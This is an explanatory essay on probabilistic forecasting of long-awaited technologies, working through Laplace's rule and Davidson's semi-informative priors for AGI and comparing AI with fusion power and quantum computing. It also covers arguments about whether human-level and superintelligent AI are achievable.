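By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first shows that after n failures, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of success in the next year is what remains:

1/(n + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the rule as adding two imaginary observations to the record, one success and one failure. Without them, dividing past successes by past attempts would give every unbuilt technology a zero chance of success.

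Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance that it would arrive in 2021 and about a 20% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2036.

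Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. The rule's results also depend on how a forecaster divides up time. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91% to 99%.

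### Davidson's version of the rule

Davidson's remedy was to start with more imaginary failures. He usually kept Laplace's one imaginary success, which he called a virtual success, and let the number of virtual failures, b, be as large as the difficulty of the task seemed to justify. In the random-number picture, p starts out as the smallest of b numbers instead of being a single random number. The chance that it is still the smallest after n more draws is

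b/(b + n),

and this is the chance that researchers are still without success after n years. Putting n = 1 shows that the chance of success in the first year, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability, is 1/(b + 1). Putting n = b gives one half, so b is also the number of years in which the technology had an even chance of arriving when work began.

If n years have already failed, the chance of success within the next m years is

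m/(b + n + m).

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability for AGI was 1/300, which makes b equal to 299. With 64 failed years behind and 16 ahead, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379,

or 4.2%, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave.

The choice between years and months no longer matters, because the forecaster can choose b to match the unit. Someone who thinks a project has a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years would set b to 180 when counting years or 2,160 when counting months, and both give the same forecast.

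The formula works for fusion power too. Suppose, as an illustration, that people in 1951 had given fusion an even chance of producing a practical power plant within 75 years. After 75 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 25 is

25/(75 + 75 + 25) = 1/7.

A forecaster with the same starting point would have put the chance of success in the first 25 years at 25/100, or one in four. Seventy-five years of failure have reduced the chance for a 25-year period from one in four to one in seven. The drop matters, but it is much smaller than a sceptic might expect.

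### Who should be surprised by failure

How much past failure lowers the estimated chance of success depends heavily on what forecasters expected at the start. The table compares the chance of success in the first 16 years of AI research, as someone would have judged it in 1956, with the chance in the next 16 years after 64 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years, judged at the start | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
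|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 64% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI over 64 years should greatly change the forecasts of people who expected success within a few years, but hardly change those of people who expected to wait for centuries, because they predicted a long period without success. Davidson concludes that this failure can't justify a very low probability of building AGI soon. People who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have been pessimistic mostly for other reasons, such as a belief that the task would take about a thousand years.

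The starting date has a fairly small effect on Davidson's probability. Counting AI research from 1650, when philosophers began trying to describe reasoning as a system of symbols, lowers it from 4.2% to 2.3%. Counting from 2000, when he estimates that computing power matching a human brain first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%.

Davidson also considered how much failure should lower a forecaster's estimate, which depends on the number of virtual successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of failure follow. With one virtual success, the hazard rate falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, as if the forecaster had known the difficulty almost exactly from the start. With 0.1, it falls to 1/1100, even though a century of failure should not surprise anyone who started at 1/100. Davidson favoured values between 0.5 and 1, and admitted that he was relying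 on intuition.

### Waits that grow with age

Setting m/(b + n + m) equal to one half gives the median remaining wait, the period in which the technology has an even chance of arriving:

m = b + n.

The wait therefore grows by a year for every year of failure. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), a letter to Physics Today, the physicist Peter Turchi recalls a similar pattern in sixty years of briefings and promises about fusion. He calls fusion a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". The reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on.

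Laplace's rule, where b is 1, reproduces Turchi's pattern almost exactly. The median wait is 11 years after 10 years of failure and 31 years after 30. With b at 75, the median wait is 85 years after 10 years of failure and 150 years after 75. It still grows with the age of the programme, but is always 75 years longer than that age.

Turchi was writing from memory, and the published forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected don't follow his pattern, since the expected wait for fusion power on the grid rose to about 28 years and then fell. His remark still matters because a forecaster who used the formula honestly would have to move the median date two years later for every year of failure, one because a year has passed and one because the task now looks harder. So a date that keeps slipping doesn't prove that the forecaster was careless or dishonest. Fusion's pioneers are easier to criticise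 because they gave short waits with great confidence.

Davidson distrusts the general rule, sometimes drawn from this pattern, that whatever has lasted for some number of years will probably last for about as many again. A new building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings last for decades. The rule works only when something has already lasted much longer than expected, so that n is far larger than b.

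Turchi gives electric rocket propulsion, which uses electricity to drive a spacecraft, as an exception to the pattern. Engineers used to tell the thirty-year joke about it, and hundreds of spacecraft now have it. He thinks frequent trials with quick results helped, because they gave engineers a measure of progress other than the passing of time. Fusion experiments are usually too large and expensive to run that often. Turchi hopes that smaller designs will change this, though he has an interest in saying so because he works for Compact Fusion Systems.

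### Technologies that never arrive

Davidson's formula assumes that a technology will arrive eventually, so it can't be used to show that it will. The chance of continued failure, b/(b + n), shrinks towards zero as n grows. With b at 299, it is 50% after about 300 years, 9% after 3,000 and 1% after 30,000. The formula allows the yearly chance p to be tiny but not exactly zero, and any constant chance above zero leads to success eventually.

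To remove this assumption, a forecaster can set aside some probability for the technology being impossible. Suppose it is 20%, with the other 80% following Davidson's formula. An impossible technology is certain to fail for n years, while a possible one fails for that long with probability b/(b + n). After n failures, the chance that the technology is impossible has become

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × b/(b + n)).

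For AGI with a first-trial probability of 1/100, b is 99. The chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible is 99/163, or 0.607, and the calculation is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.607) = 0.2/0.686 = 0.29.

The chance that AGI is impossible has risen from 20% to 29%. Under Laplace's rule, b is 1, the chance of 64 failures is only 1/65, and the same calculation gives

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0154) = 0.2/0.212 = 0.94.

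Someone who was sure that AGI would be easy if it was possible should have become 94% sure by 2020 that it was impossible. The same evidence should barely change the view of someone who expected a long wait. The next table gives this calculation for other starting points and adds the chance of AGI by 2036.

| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Chance that it is impossible, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
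|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% |

The greatest optimists and the greatest pessimists in this table end up with almost the same forecast for 2036. But the former optimists now think AGI will probably never come, while the pessimists think it probably will, after many centuries.

The physics of fusion is not in doubt, so "impossible" would mean that no amount of work will ever produce a practical power plant. Starting from a 20% probability of that, and with b at 75, the chance that fusion never becomes practical rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third.

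| | Judged in 1951 | After 75 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Practical fusion within 25 years | 20% | 9.5% |
| Practical fusion ever | 80% | 67% |

In this illustration, 75 years of failure cut the chance of success within 25 years by more than half, but cut the chance of eventual success by only a sixth. Long failure is therefore much stronger evidence against success soon than against eventual success. The size of the difference depends on the invented starting figures. A forecaster who had given fusion an even chance within ten years, as some of the pioneers did, would now think it 68% likely that fusion would never become practical.

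### Effort that fades

Even a possible technology may never arrive if people gradually lose interest in it. Suppose researchers have a 2% yearly chance of success at first, but money and talent drift away and the hazard rate halves every ten years. The yearly chances, added up over all future time, come to

0.02 × 10/ln 2 = 0.289,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For a hazard rate that falls smoothly, the chance of never succeeding is e^(−0.289), or 0.75. The technology has only a 25% chance of ever arriving.

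| Years of effort | Chance of success by then, steady 2% hazard | Chance of success by then, hazard halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% |
| 50 | 63% | 24% |
| 100 | 86% | 25% |
| Without limit | 100% | 25% |

The two programmes look similar for the first decade, and nobody ever formally ends the second. A few researchers are still working on it after a century, so a defender could truthfully say that the effort has continued. But success is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity, and the second programme's add up to 0.289. The hazard rate in Davidson's formula, 1/(b + n + 1), also falls, but so slowly that its sum grows without limit.

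Effort does fade in this way. American spending on fusion fell for years after its peak in 1984, and spending on breeder reactors collapsed in most of the countries that had tried them. Davidson partly allows for this by counting only years of sustained effort, so a year when nobody worked on the problem is not a failed attempt. But the formula then gives the chance of success after a certain amount of work, and forecasters still have to predict whether that work will happen.

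### Where the starting odds come from

Everything so far depends on the first-trial probability, which cannot be calculated. Davidson tried to estimate it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
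| Potentially transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | 10 candidates, with fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive in ten years | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | a record of how long they stayed open | about 1/170 |

Davidson considered the class of ambitious technologies the most informative. In his supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he calls a technology feasible if many experts say it will be possible eventually and a reasonable share say it may be possible within decades. Fusion power would also qualify. The class of potentially transformative technologies guards against excessive optimism. A forecaster who gave high odds to every ambitious project of 2020 would be predicting several technological revolutions per decade,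 far more than have occurred historically.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. It used a standard statistical method that counts open problems as having lasted at least until now, instead of leaving them out. It found that half the conjectures were settled within about 117 years, and that the chance of settling an open one stayed roughly constant at ln 2/117, or about 1/170 a year. This rate comes from data up to 2020 and may already be out of date, since language models have solved at least two of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems with little human help, according to Scientific American.

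Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of about 1/300. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

### Counting researchers or computing power

A year in which ten thousand people work on a problem should presumably count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried two other ways of counting attempts. In one, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because he had no idea whether AGI needed ten times the effort already made or a million times.

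The effect of counting researchers is easy to reproduce. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year over most of the last century, and Davidson took this as normal for a field of research. He estimated that the number in AI was growing by about 11%. At that rate, total effort increases about 2.5 times as fast in percentage terms, so each year of AI research counts as 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 failed years become about 159, the 16 years to 2036 become about 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

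40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 0.08.

Fast growth increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts, so the answer roughly doubles from 4.2% instead of rising 2.5-fold.

Davidson got a higher figure, 15%, when he counted computation. The price of computation fell by a factor of about a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall by another factor of a hundred by 2036 while companies spent much more. He also gave half the weight to models that exclude most of the early failures. These models count failures only from the point when developers could afford about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, on the assumption that nobody could have built AGI with less.

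Davidson then combined the three ways of counting, giving each a weight of 30% and leaving 10% for AGI being impossible. He reduced the weight of the versions that had given the highest probability of AGI before 2021.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson offered these figures in 2021 as a starting point. They are what someone might have believed after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing only how much work went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. The figures are for AGI. Superintelligent AI is a more demanding goal, and Davidson thinks his class of feasible technologies is less relevant to it.

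Growth in effort can't go on forever, and this greatly changes forecasts for the distant future. If the number of researchers levels off, each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last. Davidson considered a case in which the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, and found a 41% chance that AGI still wouldn't have arrived after 1.2 million years. When he counted calendar years instead of increases in effort, that chance was close to zero. Both versions imply that AGI will arrive eventually, but the effort-based version sets no practical limit on how long that could take.

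### When the list contains only successes

Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years, but his sample includes only technologies that were completed. He knew of this survivorship bias and chose 1/300 as his cautious estimate partly to correct for it. His formula shows how large the bias can be.

Suppose a thousand research projects began 200 years ago and followed the formula with b at 299. By now, the number that had succeeded would be

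1,000 × 200/(299 + 200) = 401.

About 200 of the projects, or 1,000 × 75/(299 + 75), would have succeeded within their first 75 years. That is about half of the 401 successes, so a historian who listed only the successes would find a median of 75 years, the same median Davidson found, although the median for all thousand projects is 299 years. The list leaves out 599 projects, including every one that will take longer than 200 years.

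This shows that we can't tell from the 11 successes whether the first-trial probability is 1/76, as they seem to suggest, or 1/300. It doesn't show that the true median for ambitious technologies is 299 years, since other figures could produce the same list, including a much larger number of failures that nobody remembers. But it does mean that b = 75 is a generous choice for fusion. With b = 299, the chance of a practical plant in the next 25 years falls from one in seven to about one in sixteen.

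The mathematical conjectures are less vulnerable because a conjecture leaves a record when someone proposes it, before anyone knows whether it will be solved. Even so, AI Impacts warns that its figures apply only to conjectures remembered as notable. A problem solved in a week seldom becomes famous, and one that nobody cared about may have been forgotten without being solved.

Davidson proposed two tests of his method as future work. The first was to find out what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and check whether the method would have given sensible probabilities. The second was to collect the technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and count how many arrived. His 2021 forecasts therefore rest on a method that he had not tested against history.

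### Choosing the class

The choice of reference class can change the forecast more than any amount of failure can. Davidson's optimistic figure of 1/50 for ambitious technologies gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while the lower limit of 1/3000 he drew from the same class gives 0.5%. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon, the only one of these four ambitions that people have achieved.

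Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are really subjective disagreements about the history of technology. They ask whether AGI would transform society, not when it will arrive, but their argument also applies to the choice of reference class. People who see history as a series of breakthroughs will choose different technologies for comparison than people who remember airships and breeder reactors.

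The count also depends on what "arrival" means. The breeder reactor was an early success if a demonstration is enough, but it is still a failure after more than seventy years if it has to compete on price. Davidson's definition of AGI requires programs that are no more expensive than a human, so a fair reference class would have to judge past technologies by their cost as well.

Davidson replies that several weak reference classes are better than one, and that together they may narrow the range even if none is convincing alone. This is reasonable, but they narrow it only modestly. His low and high estimates for 2036 differ by a factor of 18, and he set most of the weights behind them by intuition.

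The formula can give AGI a fair chance without giving the same chance to the philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. A forecaster would use very different inputs for the stone, because people have searched for it for many centuries, hardly anyone is looking now, and experts think it is impossible.

### Whether research is a series of independent attempts

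The formula treats each year of research like a ticket in a lottery with unknown odds, but inventors build on earlier work. A reader's comment on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation, illustrates this with the light bulb. Inventors had dozens of working designs before Thomas Edison's, and the first patent came about forty years earlier. Edison's bulb was cheaper and lasted longer, and it went into mass production nearly a century after the first research prototype. The chance of making such a bulb rose from almost zero in the first decade to very good in the last.

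Davidson accepts that AGI could not have arrived in 1957. To see how much this matters, he tried models in which researchers must complete several separate tasks, so the chance of success starts very low, rises for a few decades and then slowly falls. He kept the overall chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%, the same as in his simple model. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% in the simple model to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the new models shift probability from the early years to later ones.

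This reply works only if nobody knows how many tasks are left. If forecasters know that several independent tasks are unfinished, the near-term chance of success drops sharply. Davidson shows this with Laplace's rule, assuming that researchers have worked on every remaining task since 1956.

| Unfinished tasks | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

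Fusion researchers know of several unfinished tasks, such as breeding tritium, making a wall that can survive the neutrons and bringing the cost down. If there were three, and each independently had the one-in-seven chance from the earlier example, the chance of finishing them all within 25 years would be 1/343, or 0.3%. That is too pessimistic, because the tasks aren't independent. More money or a smaller reactor could help with all three. Engineers also haven't spent 75 years failing at each task, since nobody has built a full-scale tritium blanket to test. But an estimate based only on the number of failed years is probably too high, because it allows for the possibility that only one task remains.

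Davidson says his method is less useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as chip makers can by counting transistors. Fusion researchers can measure progress with the triple product, and quantum computing researchers can use the error rate of logical qubits. A count of failed years leaves out this progress, so fusion's count in 1995 would have been the same even if the triple product had never improved.

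His own forecast has the same limitation. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do in 2020, and warned that this made his probabilities for the next few years too high, because those systems were clearly not close to AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. That adjustment adds five more years of failure to the record, but still ignores how much AI improved during those years.

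## Superintelligent AI: is it achievable, and is it like fusion?

When Davidson calculated the chance of AGI, he reserved 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build it. That figure was a judgement, because no accepted theory explains what general intelligence requires. The best evidence that AGI is achievable is the human brain, which already has general intelligence.

### The brain as an existence proof

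A brain is a physical object, so the laws of physics must allow general intelligence. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible before people managed it.

The brain is a more encouraging example for AI than the Sun is for fusion. A power plant can't copy the Sun, which needs enormous gravity to hold its fuel. A human brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't require a huge machine or extreme conditions. Quantum computing has no example in nature.

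Unlike computers, though, brains are made of living cells. The strongest sceptics, among whom Fisher and Severini count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, suspect that something about biology makes intelligence impossible in other materials. A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by asking what machines will be able to do, because a program that designed better vaccines than any scientist would matter just as much if it understood nothing.

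A technology can be physically possible and still not be achievable, because humans also need a path to it. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that there probably is a path to AI, since blind evolution produced human intelligence and human engineers can probably do the same before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines his argument.

### Whether evolution was lucky

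Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people who exist will look back and find that evolution produced them, because nobody will be on the other planets to notice the failures.

The fact that humans evolved therefore can't show by itself that intelligence is easy to evolve. This is an extreme form of survivorship bias, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. The bias weakens the argument that intelligence should be within engineers' reach because evolution produced it, but it doesn't affect the argument that intelligence is physically possible, since a single lucky planet would prove that.

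Even if evolution was not lucky, engineers probably couldn't just repeat it on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. Replaying a billion years of evolution in a single year would then take

10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second.

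The estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 reached about 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on engineers finding a much more efficient method than evolution's.

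The intelligence of some other animals suggests that luck played a limited part in the evolution of brains. Crows, elephants and dolphins developed sophisticated mental abilities separately from humans. Humans could not be here to study the question unless their own ancestors had evolved intelligence, but they could be here even if these other animals had not. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to brains like those of crows, elephants and dolphins. It might still have needed luck to produce a nervous system that could grow so capable, or to get from an ape's brain to a human one.

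The other evidence is the timing of human evolution. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, the very hard locks all take about equally long, however hard they are, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so humans evolved after 80% of the time had passed. If evolution needed n extremely unlikely steps, then among planets where all n steps happen, the share that finish by the same point is 0.8ⁿ.

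| Extremely unlikely steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Evolution could have needed a handful of lucky steps, but almost certainly not hundreds. The model doesn't show how unlikely each step was, so a single step could have had odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But that step may have been the origin of life, which AI engineers don't need to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

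The strength of this evidence depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Some philosophers think people should favour theories on which more observers exist, and that approach strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Others think people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, and on this view the evidence is mixed. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not "cripple" it, though they accept that intelligence may still be exceptionally hard to evolve.

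AI systems now provide more direct evidence. A language model that solves an open problem in mathematics shows that engineers have found a way to produce at least some difficult kinds of thinking, no matter how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence.

### From human level to superintelligence

Human brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible, because no human brain greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. The case that machines could go beyond that level rests on three advantages computers have over brains.

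The first is speed. Fisher and Severini cite Bostrom's comparison, in which transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. A program wouldn't outpace a person by the same factor, because it may need many operations to do the work of one neuron. But even at only a thousand times human speed, a human-level program would do a year's work in under nine hours.

Computers can also copy what they have learned. Training a chemist takes years, but a company with a program as good as the best chemist could run as many copies as its computers could handle.

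Finally, engineers can build a computer much larger than a human skull. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence was not the goal of evolution. Cleverer animals often need more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection can favor a level of intelligence well below the physical limit.

Each of these arguments has a gap. Speed and copying increase the amount of thinking, but a million copies of a mediocre mathematician might never find a proof that one great mathematician would. Fast thinkers would also have to wait for experiments, and testing an alloy in a fusion reactor would take years however quickly someone analysed the results. A larger system will have better ideas only if intelligence keeps improving with size, which nobody can infer from human brains.

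Chess programs have played far better than any human for decades, so human ability is not the limit in every field. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it much easier to practise than politics or medicine. Superintelligence seems more likely than not to be physically possible, but the evidence is weaker than for human-level AI.

### A claimed proof that AI can't learn to be human-like

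Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that the main method of building AI will fail. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept that human thinking is a form of computation but argue that no practical method can learn it from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them, and can use any learning method that anyone ever invents. She wants a program that responds to a new situation as a person might, and it has to do only slightly better than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

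Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε,

where s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and ε is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do a little better than that.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this easy target is intractable, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps when n is 100, but one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. Their proof borrows a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable:

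1. The puzzle supplies examples that each consist of a string of bits and an answer, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.
2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning human-like behaviour. She could give it the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
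3. She could then test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat chance, a perfect program would exist. If repeated attempts failed, she could conclude that none did.
4. Her method would have solved an intractable puzzle quickly. That is a contradiction, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem similar to human minds but turn out to be different when properly tested.

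In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a flaw in the proof. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it also works on the puzzle's examples, which can follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, so a learning method can ignore every illegal move. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail at Hirahara's puzzle.

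The proof therefore shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy supports his objection by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that this task is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

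Repairing the proof would be difficult. Somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it contains patterns too hard to learn. Choosing the hardest examples would not be enough, because an AI system can be intelligent without being able to predict, for instance, messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, which nobody can learn to do. The proof would also have to allow for methods that suit the task unusually well, as some neural networks suit photographs.

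Superintelligence also doesn't have to be human-like. A program could find new proofs or design better magnets by trying ideas and checking the results, without behaving as a person would. Even a valid proof about imitating people wouldn't rule out such a program.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the brain to argue against intractability. If no physical process can produce human-level language without an impossible amount of work, then either humans exist because of an extremely unlikely accident, or a widely held assumption in computer science is false and many problems that look intractable are not. The argument is suggestive, but intractability describes how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution's success with one size of brain doesn't show that.

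Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle but out of reach in practice, and that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees on both points. The dispute doesn't change the assessment that AGI is probably achievable, though nobody has shown that it is.

### Familiar promises

Cole Donovan, a former White House science official and longtime supporter of fusion, says the promises about superintelligence are the same ones he heard about fusion. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025), he recalls being told that a revolution was close and needed only one more round of investment. He complains that exciting promises draw money away from the difficult engineering a technology needs.

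He also thinks superintelligence is in a worse position than fusion or quantum computing, because nobody knows how to measure it or whether today's chips and models are the right way to build it. He worries about what happens if it doesn't arrive. Some supporters say society should invest in AI first because superintelligence will solve problems such as climate change. If they are wrong, society will have lost that money and time, much as countries did when they built plutonium plants for breeder reactors.

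Similar promises are weak evidence about the technologies, because founders have the same reasons to sound confident whether their machine is two years away or impossible. Donovan also describes language models as "bad at math", which looks dated now that they have solved open math problems.

Before the recent boom in AI spending, some sceptics made a stronger form of the comparison, based on what experts in each field knew. They pointed out that physicists understood the laws behind fusion, had a reactor design that most of them expected to work, and had billions of dollars to build it. AI researchers had no agreed theory of intelligence and no agreed design, and their largest projects cost only tens of millions. The sceptics concluded that AGI must be at least as far away as fusion power.

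The cost comparison is now out of date. It was also misleading at the time, because it set the cost of a whole reactor against the cost of training one model and left out what the rest of the field spent on computers.

Detailed knowledge can show that a task is hard as well as that it is possible. Physicists can list what a fusion plant needs because they understand it well. Nobody can write a similar list for AGI, so its requirements could turn out to be fewer or more numerous than fusion's. Engineers have also succeeded without a theory. The Soviet tokamak outperformed its rivals in 1968 although nobody really knew why, and AI developers have often improved their systems without knowing why the changes worked.

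Understanding a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. Nazi Germany planned a network of giant trains on tracks three metres wide, about twice the usual width. Engineers understood railways well, but nobody built the network.

People who expect AGI sooner reply that experts have been too optimistic about fusion and too pessimistic about AI. Many recent predictions about AI have been too pessimistic, but the whole record has not. In 1957, the economist Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Looking only at the last ten years therefore makes AI seem easier, and less like fusion, than looking at the last seventy.

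### Views of history

Fisher and Severini think the disagreement comes more from choices like this one about how to read history than from technical facts. People who think AI will inevitably transform society disagree with the sceptics on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down.

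The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too. Past data can't easily settle their dispute, because the early part of a curve that levels off looks much like the early part of one that never does.

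Forecasters have made mistakes with both accelerating and levelling curves. Starting from the growth of coal mining, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to stop at around 72% of people. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

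Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can be certain of AGI on such grounds, but they ask too much when they say that anyone who expects it soon must show that progress will stay exponential, because slower progress would be enough if the goal were near. Some of the disagreement is technical, since researchers can test whether larger models perform better and whether the gains are shrinking.

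Their best evidence for a slowdown is economists' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research has grown faster than that requires. Davidson estimates that the number of AI researchers grew by about 11% a year, which doubles it in under seven years. That growth can't continue forever, and productivity may be falling faster in AI than in other fields.

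Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help to bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable will race to build it first. But the effort that belief inspires doesn't guarantee a workable technology. Governments believed in breeder reactors for decades, for example, but the reactors still cost too much.

### Five points of comparison

Promises and views of history are hard to weigh, so comparing the conditions under which engineers work is more useful. The spending figures in the table are rough, and the fusion figure leaves out spending by most governments.

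| | Fusion power | Quantum computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do intermediate versions sell? | Only niche products; no electricity | A little, mostly to researchers | Yes, widely |
| How long does one trial take? | Years or decades for a large new machine | About a year for a new chip | Hours for a small model, months for a large one |
| How much do people spend each year? | At least $5 billion | A few billion dollars | Several hundred billion dollars in capital spending by large technology companies in 2026, not all of it for AI research |
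| Can researchers measure the distance to the goal? | Yes for the physics, less well for the cost | Yes, from error rates and numbers of logical qubits | Only for particular tasks |
| Is the goal well defined? | Yes, electricity at a competitive price | Yes for breaking RSA-2048, less so for general usefulness | No |

AI has earlier sales, shorter trials and more spending behind it than fusion. A fusion company earns nothing from electricity until its plant works, so it depends on investors and governments to keep funding it until then. AI companies can sell each new model and use some of the income to develop the next.

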